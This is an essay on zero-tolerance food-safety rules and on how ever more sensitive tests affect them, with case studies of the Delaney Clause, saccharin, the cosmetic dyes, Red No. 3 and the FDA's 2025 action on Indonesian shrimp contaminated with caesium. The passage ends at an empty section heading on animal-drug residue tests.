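# Zero-tolerance risk standards and how regulators respond to detectable residual risk

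## What zero tolerance means when tests grow more sensitive

A zero-tolerance rule makes any confirmed amount of a hazard a violation. Governments have adopted such rules for some food additives, residues of certain veterinary drugs and some bacteria in ready-to-eat food. Most other safety laws set a limit and permit anything below it. The difference mattered less in the 1950s, when laboratories could detect only fairly large amounts of most chemicals. Instruments have since become thousands or millions of times more sensitive. Regulators with zero-tolerance rules now find traces that their predecessors could not detect, and must ban them, ignore them or redefine them. AI developers face a related problem when they test a model for dangerous abilities and get a faint positive result.

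In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted against food contamination below its own intervention level. In early August it found caesium-137, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission, in one sample of frozen shrimp from Indonesia, at about 68 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). The intervention level for caesium-137 in food is 1,200, nearly eighteen times as much, and the shipment never reached the US market. The FDA still barred the firm's shrimp from entry, warned the public against certain products the firm had already shipped, and worked with retailers to recall shipments that had not triggered an alarm. Wider screening found 732 becquerels per kilogram in a sample of cloves from another Indonesian firm, again below the intervention level. On October 3 the FDA (2025) announced that it would require safety certificates for shrimp and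 spices from certain regions of Indonesia, its first use of a power granted by Congress. The main region is Java, home to about 150 million people. Consumer Reports quoted a nuclear engineer, Steven Biegalski, who saw no reason for consumers to panic.

The FDA had a numerical limit but came close to zero tolerance in practice, blocking the firms whose products had detectable caesium. It gave two reasons. Eating such food for years, on top of radiation from other sources, could harm health, and the shrimp appeared to come from insanitary conditions. The second reason doesn't depend on 68 becquerels being dangerous, because it treats the reading as a sign of problems at the factory. By December there was more evidence of contamination. The Jakarta Post's *US once again recalls imported Indonesian shrimp over Cs-137 findings* (2025) reported a further recall and the Indonesian environment ministry's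 destruction of 5.7 tonnes of contaminated shrimp.

### Three rules called "zero"

People use "zero tolerance" for three different rules, and better tests affect each of them differently.

Some laws ban a substance once scientists have found it hazardous at any dose, regardless of the dose people would actually get. The best-known is the Delaney Clause, the US ban on food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. In *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, the law professor Richard Merrill (1988) gives the natural reading, which is that once the FDA has concluded that a substance is a food additive and causes cancer in animals, it may not approve it, even if consumers would face no significant risk. More animal testing widens such a ban by lengthening the list of known carcinogens. More sensitive chemical analysis widens it too. In an earlier article, Merrill noted that chemists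 had begun to find traces in food of packaging materials they had once thought incapable of migrating, which made those materials potential "additives".

Other laws forbid any detectable amount of a hazard in a product. These are zero-tolerance rules in the strict sense, and one example is the European Union's ban on residues of the antibiotic chloramphenicol in food. A laboratory test of the product decides whether it complies. The review *Global Regulatory Mandates as Drivers for Advanced Chemical Analysis in Food Safety* explains that laboratories have to interpret "zero tolerance" as "non-detection" because no instrument can measure absolute zero. The legal text can therefore stay the same for decades while the amount that violates it shrinks as instruments become more sensitive.

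Under a zero-risk standard, regulators refuse approval if there is any risk of a named harm, however unlikely. Compliance depends on an estimate of probability, and for a substance that might cause cancer, that estimate is almost never exactly zero. Better data can show that the risk is one in a billion, but not that there is none.

In practice, a statute that bans adding a substance can become a ban on detectable amounts when the substance arrives by accident. Officials have also used zero as a placeholder. Under an older US pesticide procedure described by the National Academies, the FDA could set a "tolerance of zero" when the safety data were inadequate. Because that kind of zero reflects a lack of knowledge, a later violation of it is weak evidence of danger.

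### Why zero looked reasonable around 1960

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk is the chance that the harm happens, given how much people are exposed to the hazard. For most poisons, a dose-response relationship links the two. The chance or severity of harm rises with the dose, and below some dose the body copes. *Risks, risk assessment and risk competence in toxicology* traces this idea back 500 years to the physician Paracelsus and adds that public debate mostly ignores it.

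The toxicologist Allan Felsot (1998), in *Numbers, Numbers Everywhere—And Not a Drop of Meaning*, uses the insecticide DDT as an example. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that a person can take in 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight daily for life without appreciable risk, or 5 micrograms a day for a 10-kilogram child. Some rivers and lakes contain about 10 nanograms of DDT per litre. A child would have to drink 500 litres of this water a day to reach that limit, so the risk from drinking it is close to nil even though DDT is hazardous.

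Carcinogens seemed to be an exception. If damage to the DNA of one cell can start a tumour, there may be no dose that carries zero risk. According to Merrill, proponents of the Delaney Clause relied on a version of this premise, that nobody could determine a safe level for some carcinogens. But even if risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose, a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk, which may be too small to care about. In 1958, though, scientists had little ability to estimate the risk from a given exposure, and legislators without such an estimate had some reason to prefer a ban.

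A ban also seemed likely to affect few substances. In 1957 W. C. Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who was arguing for a prohibition, could name only four direct food additives, eight food colours and three classes of contaminants as likely targets. Chemists at the time usually reported pesticide residues below 0.05 parts per million as zero because their methods could not detect them, so a zero standard in effect allowed small residues.

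### Detection limits and the vanishing zero

Chemists express small concentrations as proportions. One part per million (ppm) is a milligram in a kilogram, one part per billion (ppb) is a microgram in a kilogram, and one part per trillion (ppt) is a nanogram in a kilogram. Food Safety Magazine's *Chasing “Zero” in Chemical Contaminant Analysis* (2006) compares these proportions to distances: 1 ppm is an inch in 16 miles, 1 ppb an inch in 16,000 miles, and 1 ppt an inch in 16 million miles. One part per quadrillion (ppq) is a thousandth of 1 ppt.

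The detection limit is the smallest amount that a given test can reliably tell apart from none. Every instrument gives slightly varying readings even on a clean sample, so the limit is set statistically, at the level above which noise is an unlikely explanation. The chemist Lloyd Currie stresses that the limit belongs to a specific measurement process, not to the chemical. "Not detected" therefore means little unless the laboratory's method is known. Results at or near the limit, called trace findings, are the least reliable that a laboratory produces. Felsot writes that analytical chemists are horrified when regulators put a legal limit in that range, because false positives and false negatives are both common.

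These limits have fallen a long way. The dates below come from *Chasing the Dioxin Detection Dragon* (Merrill, Felsot and Focant, 2016).

| Date | What laboratories could measure | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until 1955 | Pesticide residues down to about 0.05 ppm | Merrill |
| 1960s | Pesticides in human fat, in the ppm range | Focant |
| 1979 | Substances in food at ppt levels, in some cases as routine | Merrill |
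| After 1988 | Dioxins (toxic by-products of burning and industry) in blood serum, at ppq levels | Focant |
| 1996 | About 335 attograms of the most toxic dioxin (an attogram is a billionth of a billionth of a gram) | Focant |
| 1998 | ppb routinely, ppt increasingly, ppq with sophisticated work | Felsot |

By 1979, tests had improved from detecting parts per thousand to detecting parts per trillion. That is a billionfold gain, though the FDA scientist Albert Kolbye, whom Merrill quotes, described it as millionfold. Chemists came to call the effect the "vanishing zero", because amounts they had reported as zero under one method became measurable under the next. For some contaminants, tests can now detect amounts far below the legal limit. *SERS-Based Detection of Food Contaminants*, a review of a laser-based technique, lists a test for aflatoxin, a cancer-causing mould toxin, that can detect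 concentrations about 25,000 times lower than the Chinese legal limit of 20 ppb.

More sensitive tests produce more positive results even when contamination has not changed. Kolpin, Goolsby and Thurman (1995), in *Pesticides in near-surface aquifers*, compared two US Geological Survey studies of groundwater in the Midwest, which found pesticides in 28.4% of samples in 1991 and 59.0% in 1992. The rate doubled because the second study used reporting limits up to 20 times lower and looked for three times as many metabolites, the compounds that pesticides break down into, not because farmers had doubled their spraying. For the weedkiller atrazine alone, detections more than doubled when the reporting limit fell from 0.10 to 0.01 micrograms per litre, and the researchers saw no sign that the count would level off with still better methods. No sample exceeded a legal limit or health advisory, but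 five of the six compounds detected most often were metabolites that had no drinking-water standard.

Sometimes the newly detectable amounts matter. PFAS are long-lasting industrial chemicals, and two of the best studied are PFOS and PFOA. An earlier national survey of mostly large US water systems, summarised by the AAAS EPI Center, found PFOS in 1.9% of systems and PFOA in 2.4%, at reporting limits of 40 and 20 ppt. By the next survey, the reporting limit for PFOA had dropped to 4 ppt, according to Water Online (2024). EPA's *The Fifth Unregulated Contaminant Monitoring Rule (UCMR 5) Data Summary* (2025) shows that 12.0% of large systems had an average above the legal limit the agency set for PFOS in 2024, and 10.8% had one above the limit for PFOA. The two surveys' figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts detections and the second counts averages above a health standard.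 EPA also notes that compliance with the legal limits depends on separate monitoring, not on the survey results. Still, many of the systems with averages above the 2024 limits would probably have had no detections at the older reporting limits, so an undetected amount in 2015 was not necessarily harmless by the standard the agency later set.

In both examples, a regulator cannot judge the danger from detection alone. The EPA sets its minimum reporting levels by what laboratories can measure, without reference to health effects. *Progress of analytical methods and impact on international trade*, from the United Nations food agency (FAO), similarly explains that for veterinary drugs with no legal residue limit, the level at which laboratories must report a residue depends on their equipment. That level therefore differs from region to region, although the risk to consumers does not.

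### What a clean test can show

A clean test shows that the amount of a chemical in the sample was probably below the detection limit. Felsot calculates that a litre of water with 1 part per quadrillion of DDT contains over a billion DDT molecules, and the equipment of 1998 would routinely have failed to detect them.

A second gap lies between the samples tested and everything else. If an event, such as a contaminated package, occurs with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the value that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, that value is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the event rate after *n* trials with no events, and the result is known as the rule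 of three.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, because a process with a 1% failure rate would still get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged fellow surgeons to use this "rule of three". Some of those surgeons were claiming zero mortality for new endoscopic operations based on a finite series of patients.

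The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases of interest; 300 packages from one good day at one factory are closer to a single trial. It also assumes that the test catches the event whenever it occurs. If the test catches only half of the events, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The bound is also pessimistic by design. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds, and that comparisons become incoherent when they use the rule for one option and ordinary estimates for another. This is a fair reason not to treat 3/*n* as a best guess, but a clean record still does not mean that the rate is zero.

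Money spent on more sensitive tests also can't be spent on testing more samples. According to Food Safety Magazine, when testing moves from cheap kits to expensive instruments, fewer laboratories can do it and the number of samples tends to fall. A regulator may then have a lower detection limit but know less about what is in the food supply.

### Alternatives to zero

Regulators who don't want a zero have four main options:

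- A de minimis exception lets them disregard risks or amounts too small to matter, even where the statute itself gives no number.
- A negligible-risk standard permits risk below a stated number. Turner (2011) describes the one that Congress adopted in 1996 for pesticide residues in food: no more than a one-in-a-million risk of cancer.
- An action level is a stated amount at or above which a regulator acts against a product, like the 1,200 becquerels for caesium. Where the FDA has set no level for a contaminant, its guidance allows it to act at the smallest detectable amount, so zero is the default.
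- A duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, familiar from British workplace law, has no number in it. Whoever creates the risk must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth, and the law accepts the residual risk, the risk that remains after that.

(A one-in-a-million risk has nothing to do with a concentration of one part per million. Explainers do confuse the two: Michigan State University's *Food & Ingredient Safety* (2021) gives the FDA's de minimis risk level as "1 ppm".)

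All of these require someone to judge how small a risk is or how much a precaution is worth, and defenders of zero object mainly to that judgment. Merrill thought the FDA's move towards a one-in-a-million test was arguably sound policy, but only if one accepts that risk assessment can reliably estimate human cancer risks at low doses. Someone who doubts that, or who expects industry to influence the estimate, can understand toxicology and still prefer a cruder rule. Zero is also useful against fraud. The Food Safety Magazine article, though otherwise sceptical of chasing zero, recommended the lowest possible detection limit for Sudan I, a banned industrial dye that traders had used to colour chilli powder. Nobody has a legitimate reason to add the dye, so even a trace is evidence of misconduct.

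### How to recognise paralysis, evasion and overreaction

Critics say that zero-tolerance rules go wrong in three ways. Each charge is easy to make and needs its own evidence.

Paralysis occurs when a regulator or company puts off a decision, or avoids testing, because a finding would force a drastic result. Delay alone doesn't show it, since agencies are slow under every kind of rule. Better evidence would be a record of officials or managers saying they waited because of the forced outcome, or a drop in voluntary testing once positive results became binding. It also helps to know how fast the same agency decided about a similar hazard under a rule with a numerical limit. Merrill, who had been the FDA's chief counsel in the 1970s, thought the agency was probably readier to find that a new additive causes cancer than that a familiar one does. He offered this as a guess, and without evidence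 of the kinds described here, it remains a suspicion.

Evasion means that a rule remains law but officials or companies choose definitions, categories or test methods so that it does not apply. Merrill expected administrators who think a mandate no longer makes sense to narrow the cases it covers or reinterpret it. Evasion is hard to distinguish from the ordinary interpretation that every statute needs, but timing helps. If an agency redefines a category after an awkward finding about a substance, the new definition excludes that substance, and people keep eating as much of it as before, that is good evidence of evasion. An exception that the legislature wrote into the law at the start is not evidence of evasion. An agency that evades a foolish rule may leave the public no worse off, so showing that evasion occurred does not show that the outcome was bad.

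An overreaction is a response whose cost or added risk is out of proportion to the risk it removes. Identifying one requires estimates of both, including any harm from whatever people use instead. A high cost or a tiny dose alone is not enough evidence. The response to the Indonesian shrimp looks like a clear case if its only benefit was to keep shrimp with 68 becquerels of caesium per kilogram out of American food. But if the reading was the first sign of an uncontrolled source of caesium near food-processing plants, the benefit also includes whatever contaminated food later checks kept out, and that amount can't be estimated from a single sample.

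## The US ban on food dyes and sweeteners that cause cancer in animals

The Delaney Clause has been in force for more than sixty years, and its history shows what officials do when a rule with no lower limit applies to something they consider safe. Congress wrote separate versions for food additives (1958), colour additives (1960) and drugs given to farm animals. The animal-drug version makes an exception for drugs that leave no residue in food. Under the food-additive version, the FDA may not treat an additive as safe if eating it turns out to "induce cancer" in people or animals, or if other appropriate safety tests show the same effect. The colour version uses nearly the same words for dyes that people swallow. For other dyes, such as hair colouring, a test counts only if it is appropriate to that kind of use.

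Each version accompanies a general safety rule, under which the FDA considers how much of the additive people will consume, how it adds to similar substances in the diet, and what safety margin experts recommend. The agency may approve the additive if it is reasonably certain that no harm will result. This rule does not apply to carcinogens. Judge Stephen Williams (1987), in *Public Citizen v. Young*, reduced the clause to "If A, then B": if the FDA finds that an additive causes cancer in people or animals, it must refuse approval. Scientists can argue about whether an additive causes cancer, but once the FDA finds that it does, the agency must refuse approval regardless of the dose, the probability of cancer or the additive's benefits.

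Before 1958 the FDA could act against an additive only after it was on sale and the agency had evidence of harm. A law passed that year required approval before sale. Armstrong and Dunaif, who want Congress to consider repealing the law's cancer clause, write in *Food Additive Reform* that James Delaney, a congressman from Queens, New York, proposed it while his wife was ill with cancer. Earlier law had banned harmful dyes outright, but the 1960 colour law relaxed this by letting the FDA set safe amounts for those that did not cause cancer.

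### Flemming's argument

Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, defended the clause before a House committee in 1960. He said he had no basis for asking Congress for discretion, because nobody could say with any assurance how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. Critics complained that the clause took judgment away from scientists. Flemming replied that scientists had full discretion to decide whether a substance caused cancer in animals, but beyond that point had no reliable knowledge to judge by. He added that people already took in some carcinogens unavoidably, which made it more important to keep manufacturers from deliberately adding others. If scientists found a sound way to set safe levels, he said, his department would ask Congress for the authority to use it, because he wanted elected representatives to examine the evidence and decide.

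Some witnesses told the committee that safe levels existed. Others proposed letting the secretary allow a tiny amount of a carcinogen if a group of scientists concluded that it was probably harmless. A chemical manufacturers' representative objected to having to go back to Congress after every scientific breakthrough. The committee rejected these proposals because they would weaken the clause. Several legislators also thought that little of value would be lost under a ban. Delaney said that colours had no value except "eye appeal", and another member was willing to do without the brighter shades of lipstick if nobody could make them safely.

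Flemming's argument depends only on nobody knowing which doses are safe, not on a single molecule being dangerous, so it weakens as knowledge improves. By the 1980s toxicologists distinguished substances that start a cancer from those that only promote tumour growth. Theory and data suggested that the first kind had no safe threshold and that the second kind did. Flemming had foreseen something like this and promised to return to Congress, but the clause did not require anyone to check whether his premise still held.

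### Saccharin

In 1977 the FDA applied the clause to saccharin, a sweetener that millions of people wanted. Saccharin had been in use long before 1958 and had counted as "generally recognized as safe", a category that Congress had exempted from the definition of a food additive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A history of saccharin*, it lost that status in 1972 after it was found to increase bladder cancer in rats, but it stayed on sale under an interim regulation. Canadian researchers then confirmed that large amounts caused cancer in rats, and the FDA proposed a ban. American Heritage recounts that FDA officials said the law gave them no choice. The agency had already banned the rival sweetener cyclamate in 1969, and the public reacted furiously to the proposed saccharin ban. In April the FDA offered to allow saccharin as tablets or powder but not in prepared foods and drinks.

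That did not satisfy Congress, which blocked the ban for 18 months in *Public Law 95-203* (1977). The moratorium stopped the FDA from restricting saccharin based only on studies it already had, so new evidence could still have justified action. Congress also required a label that began with a warning that the product might be hazardous to consumers' health. Reason's *Saccharin Saga* reproduces the label's text from an Associated Press report. The Delaney Clause has no such option between approval and prohibition, and only Congress could create one.

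The saccharin case took another 23 years to resolve. Congress extended the moratorium, and in 1981 the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, listed saccharin as "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in people. The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991, and a 1996 law ended the warnings in shops. In 2000 the programme took saccharin off its list because of further data, including human studies. On December 21 of that year, President Clinton signed the law that ended the warning label on products, as Food Engineering reported.

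Critics of the clause often cite saccharin as proof that it bans harmless things. Later evidence supports them on saccharin, but Congress didn't have that evidence in 1977, when it kept a suspected carcinogen on sale because people liked it, so the good outcome may have been luck. The episode also shows that going back to Congress, as Flemming had proposed, could work for a popular product, though few voters would write to Congress about a dye such as Orange No. 17.

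### The FDA looks for its own exception

Meanwhile the FDA was growing more confident that it could estimate small cancer risks. Cooper (1985), who was the agency's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, described this change in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*. The FDA first made such estimates for drug residues in meat and later applied the same reasoning to impurities in dyes.

In 1980 the FDA used a risk estimate to approve lead acetate, the colouring agent in a hair dye called Grecian Formula, although the ingredient itself caused cancer in animals. A radioactive tracer study found that about half a microgram of lead passed through the scalp at each application, compared with at least 35 micrograms already in a normal person's blood. The FDA decided that feeding studies were not "appropriate" tests for a hair dye with so little absorption and such a low estimated risk. The wording of the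 clause for external dyes left some room for this decision, but as Cooper put it, the official question had changed from whether the carcinogen was present to whether it was safe.

No such argument was available for the next six dyes, which the FDA concluded in 1982 and 1983 caused cancer in animals. Its food-safety centre recommended banning all six. The cosmetics trade association took the matter to the White House budget office and the health department. It argued that five of the dyes posed trivial risks, and that the sixth caused tumours only through an intermediate illness that would not occur in people. (That description fits Red No. 3.) The centre replied that nobody could do a proper risk assessment for the five, because each was a complex mixture, and neither its cancer-causing component nor the rate at which it passed through skin was known.

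The health secretary, Margaret Heckler, or someone on her immediate staff overruled the centre. In June 1985 the FDA refused a petition to ban the dyes and sent the scientific questions to a panel of outside government scientists, who reported numerical risk estimates that September. A House committee had by then concluded, with no member objecting, that the failure to ban the dyes clearly violated the law. Cooper thought that an exception for trivial risks would be good policy but that only Congress should make it, and he warned that a court might overrule the agency.

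### Public Citizen v. Young

In August 1986 the FDA approved two of the dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for externally applied cosmetics. It found that both caused cancer in laboratory animals and rejected the industry's objections to the tests. It also conceded that a strictly literal reading of the clause would forbid approval. But the panel had estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in 9 million for Red No. 19, and the FDA claimed an inherent power to disregard risks below one in a million. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals in court.

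Multiplying a risk by the number of people exposed gives the expected number of cases. The United States then had about 240 million people.

| Lifetime risk | What it describes | Expected cases if all 240 million people ran that risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 19 billion | Orange No. 17, worst case | 0.01 |
| 1 in 9 million | Red No. 19, worst case | 27 |
| 1 in 1 million | The FDA's proposed cut-off | 240 |

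Twenty-seven cases over a lifetime of about 70 years is roughly one every two and a half years, when the US already had 450,000 new cancer cases a year in 1960. The real number would have been lower, since many people never wear make-up and the panel had used cautious assumptions. The cut-off had larger implications than either dye because it would have allowed up to 240 cases for each of the many additives the FDA regulates.

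Williams accepted the estimates as accurate for the purposes of the case and agreed that the risks were trivial. Eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days carries a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, as does spending 17 hours a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger, instead of in Washington. (Armstrong and Dunaif change the 17 hours to 17 days.) Red No. 19 carried a ninth of that risk. American courts usually presume that an agency may ignore trivial matters unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". The court decided, "with some reluctance", that Congress had been that rigid in this case.

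The court relied mainly on the statute's text. Congress had given the FDA wide discretion over every other hazard in the neighbouring paragraph but withheld it for carcinogens. The legislative history supported this reading, since the House committee had considered and rejected a proposal very like the FDA's new policy. The government argued that Congress had meant only to forbid the FDA to guess at a safe threshold, and that a calculated, negligible risk was different. Williams thought this weakened the government's case, because if the FDA could not approve a dose that might carry no risk at all, it could hardly approve one with a small but real risk. An exception would also save the agency no work, because it could call a risk trivial only after full animal tests and a risk assessment.

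The cosmetics association warned that the same reading of the food-additive clause would ban vitamins C and D, calcium and protein, all of which researchers had by then linked to cancer in animals. Williams answered that the court was ruling only on colours, which have no exemption for substances generally recognized as safe. He expected that if the food clause ever threatened essential nutrients, the FDA would tell Congress and Congress would respond, much as it had over saccharin.

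After Public Citizen went to court, the FDA made a second argument: "induce cancer" was a legal term of art, so a dye could cause cancer in laboratory animals without "inducing" it in the legal sense. The court rejected this as the same exception in different words. The argument was a clear case of evasion, since the FDA introduced the new definition only after the dyes were found to cause cancer in animals, and the definition would have kept both on sale. In its defence, the FDA acted in public and explained its reasons.

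Williams also warned that the clause could make people less safe. The general safety rule tolerates some risk from substances that are toxic but don't cause cancer. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of one in 20 million may therefore switch to a toxic one with a risk of one in 10 million. Among 240 million people, that would mean 24 expected cases of harm instead of 12. As far as the court could tell, nobody had raised this possibility with Congress in 1960. The example is hypothetical, and the court named no actual case, but it shows that the strictest rule for one hazard may not minimise total harm.

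The court suggested that it might well be time for Congress to change the law. Congress did not change the additive clauses, and in 1992 another appeals court applied the same strict reading to pesticides in *Les v. Reilly*.

### Six flavourings and their natural twins

FDA's *Food Additive Regulations; Synthetic Flavoring Agents and Adjuvants* (2018) withdrew approval for six synthetic flavourings under the clause, although it stated that the agency was reasonably certain they did no harm at the levels in food. The six were benzophenone, ethyl acrylate, methyl eugenol, myrcene, pulegone and pyridine. Environmental and consumer groups had petitioned the FDA to withdraw approval for these and a seventh, styrene, using the government's own animal studies. The FDA removed styrene because the industry had stopped using it.

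All six also occur naturally. Coffee contains pyridine, basil contains methyl eugenol and peppermint contains pulegone, and these foods and their extracts remained legal. The clause applies to what manufacturers add, so it can forbid a synthetic molecule but not the identical molecule in a basil leaf. The petitioners also asked for a "zero tolerance" for the seven substances, which the FDA declined to consider because they had used the wrong procedure. Such a rule would have been hard to enforce for pyridine, because an ordinary test would not distinguish the synthetic flavouring from the pyridine in coffee.

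### Red No. 3

Red No. 3, or erythrosine, gives sweets, icing and some medicines a cherry-red colour. The government first listed it in 1907. In 1969 the FDA permanently listed it for food and for drugs that people swallow, but its listing for cosmetics and external drugs stayed provisional. The 1960 law had allowed provisional listing for two and a half years for dyes already in use, with extensions while testing continued. The FDA was still granting extensions in 1987.

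The evidence against the dye comes from two long-term feeding studies in rats, which Borzelleca and colleagues published together in 1987. The highest dose was 4% of the animals' diet, and male rats developed thyroid tumours. If a rat eats about a twentieth of its weight a day, that dose is roughly 2,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The FDA's estimate of the highest human exposure is 0.25 milligrams per kilogram, about 8,000 times less. The dye appears to raise the level of a hormone that makes the thyroid grow, and the overgrowth can turn into tumours. Rodents are much more sensitive than people to this kind of hormonal change. Researchers found no such cancers in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs.

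In *Public Citizen v. Young*, the court left open whether the clause covers a dye that causes cancer only indirectly, because the FDA was still studying the question. In February 1990 the agency let the dye's provisional listing for cosmetics and external drugs end because of the rat tumours, but it kept the permanent listing for food. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, petitioned about the dye in 2008 and, with others, in 2022. California passed its own ban in October 2023.

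The FDA finally revoked the food and drug uses in January 2025, "as a matter of law". In its order (Federal Register, 2025), the agency agreed with industry on nearly every scientific point but ruled against it. The FDA accepted commenters' arguments that the dye doesn't damage DNA and that the rat tumours meant little for people. It also concluded that the dye met the general standard of reasonable certainty of no harm. But it held that the clause makes no distinction between direct and indirect carcinogens, which ruled out an exemption for indirect carcinogens that the court had left open in 1987. It also refused to convene an advisory committee, saying that no scientific judgment remained to be made.

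In the order, the FDA puts the highest exposure without thyroid hormone effects in male rats at 35.8 milligrams per kilogram a day. It says this is 210 times the highest human exposure, but dividing the two published figures gives 143, which is still a large margin. In a notice to the public, the FDA (2025) said that the dye causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that does not occur in humans. In the order, however, it wrote that the exact mechanism in rats was still undetermined and that the tumours were of "limited relevance" to people. The evidence is reassuring, but the FDA presented it as more settled in the public notice than in the order.

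Food manufacturers have until January 15, 2027 to stop using Red No. 3, and makers of ingested drugs have until January 18, 2028. Food made before the deadline may still be sold afterwards. In July 2025 the FDA (2025) wrote to manufacturers to encourage them to stop sooner. Some did, including McKee Foods, which makes Little Debbie snacks and stands by the safety of its products, according to WSOC-TV's *Owner of Little Debbie snacks will remove artificial food dyes*. In autumn 2026, WKFR's *Popular Candies Sold in Michigan Contain a Dye the FDA Is Banning* listed sweets with Red No. 3 that were still legally on sale for Halloween.

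### The petitioners and the industry

The petitioners found the delay in banning Red 3 strange. *FDA Bans the Use of Red 3 Dye* (Roguero Caler, 2025) quotes CSPI's president, Peter Lurie, who called it a paradox that the dye was illegal in lipstick but legal in children's sweets. Consumer groups had made a similar case about the flavourings. Erik Olson of the Natural Resources Defense Council said that the law clearly keeps cancer-causing chemicals out of food, and the petitioners complained that the label "artificial flavors" hid these chemicals from shoppers. A scientist at one of the groups praised the rule's simplicity.

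The ban's simplicity matters because a risk estimate depends on assumptions, and the choice among them is partly a matter of policy, as Williams acknowledged. In 1985 the FDA's food-safety centre said nobody could estimate the risk of the disputed dyes. The trade association lobbied the department, and within months a panel had produced figures as low as one in 19 billion. The panel may well have been right, but a consumer who gets only colour from a dye has little reason to accept that process in place of a ban.

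The industry replies that the clause applies the wrong test. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) criticised it for not requiring the FDA to consider whether cancer in animals has any meaningful connection with cancer in people, which makes approved colours easy to challenge. The flavour manufacturers' association made the same point in 2018, distinguishing a hazard in a high-dose rodent study from a risk to consumers. Armstrong and Dunaif add that total calories, fat and protein have far more to do with diet-related cancer than traces of additives, so the clause makes the FDA focus on the wrong things. Samuels, in *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause*, also wants Congress to update the law, and worries that banning substances the FDA calls safe reduces trust in the agency.

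The industry has the stronger scientific argument on Red No. 3, but the FDA has conceded that the petitioners have the stronger legal case. Data on rat thyroids can't settle their underlying disagreement about whether regulators can be trusted to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

### Why the food ban took 35 years

Part of the explanation is procedural. The cosmetic listing was provisional and expired unless the FDA renewed it, while the food listing was permanent and continued unless the FDA repealed it. Doing nothing therefore removed the dye from lipstick but kept it in sweets, so the paradox Lurie complained of can be explained without assuming anything about anyone's motives.

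There is fair evidence of paralysis in the 1980s, when the FDA's scientists recommended banning the six dyes and the department held back. Paralysis is harder to argue after 1990, because the agency had already found that Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats and so was not avoiding that finding. The order's history of the dye ends with the 1990 decision and gives no reason for the wait. Armstrong and Dunaif, who are critics of the clause, write that the FDA generally tried to avoid applying it. This is plausible, but they don't document why officials waited to act on this dye.

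The FDA says it had no discretion, which counts against the more attractive explanation that it exercised sensible discretion because, on its present view of the science, nobody was in danger. If officials in the 1990s thought the dye harmless, they could have asked Congress for an exemption, as Flemming had promised and the court had suggested, or announced that the matter was a low priority and defended that choice. The FDA instead left CSPI's 2008 petition without a final answer for more than sixteen years.

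Neglect fits the facts best. The listing continued by default, the health stakes looked small, and no deadline forced the FDA to decide until outsiders pressed it to. The FDA acted on the 2022 petition less than two years after announcing it. The flavourings decision also followed a petition, and by then the petitioners had gone to a federal appeals court. The FDA's November 2026 revocation of the authorization for a solvent in fruit-marking inks, reported in Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026), followed a petition too. The clause is written to operate automatically, but in these cases the FDA applied it only after a petition.

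If the FDA is right that the dye doesn't cause cancer in humans the way it does in rats, the delay in banning it from food probably caused no cancers, and the eventual ban will prevent none. But for 35 years the agency kept the dye out of lipstick because it caused cancer in animals while allowing it in children's sweets, which left parents with no good way to tell which decision reflected the danger.

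## How the FDA defined "no residue" for animal drugs and solvents

Congress wrote one exception into the Delaney Clause. After 1958 the FDA concluded that it could not approve any carcinogen as an additive to animal feed, because feed counts as food under the law. This kept off the market several products that were expected to make livestock cheaper, most notably feed containing diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that speeds growth. It also distorted competition by favouring two groups of firms, as Merrill (1978) explains in *Regulating Carcinogens in Food*. Firms that sold such drugs as implants could avoid the additive law if the FDA thought the drug would not reach the meat, and a few feed producers could rely on informal approvals from the mid-1950s.

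In 1962 Congress allowed carcinogenic additives in animal feed, provided that they do not harm the animals and that "no residue of the additive will be found" in the meat, milk or eggs by FDA-approved test methods. Congress later put nearly the same words into the law on animal drugs.

The main clause applies whenever a manufacturer adds a carcinogen to food, but the DES exception depends on whether an approved test finds the carcinogen in the meat. A residue too small for that test to find is therefore, in Merrill's words, "legally not present", even if a better test would detect it.

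It isn't clear that Congress understood this. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel found the record contradictory in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995). Abraham Ribicoff, the health secretary in 1962, told a House committee that the ban on any amount of a carcinogen would "remain unimpaired". Representative Leonor Sullivan didn't believe it. She reminded the House that officials had considered a hormone drug given to chickens safe, but new tests then found a carcinogen in the chickens' skin and the government spent $10 million removing them from sale. No member disputed her account, but the House rejected her amendment to delete the exception.

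Industry, by contrast, worried that the FDA would keep adopting more sensitive tests and cancelling old approvals. Flemming had addressed this concern in 1960, when he first proposed the exception. He wrote that his department would apply a "rule of reason" in deciding how sensitive a test had to be, and would not demand a new test until scientific developments clearly showed the need.

### From a rat study to a test method

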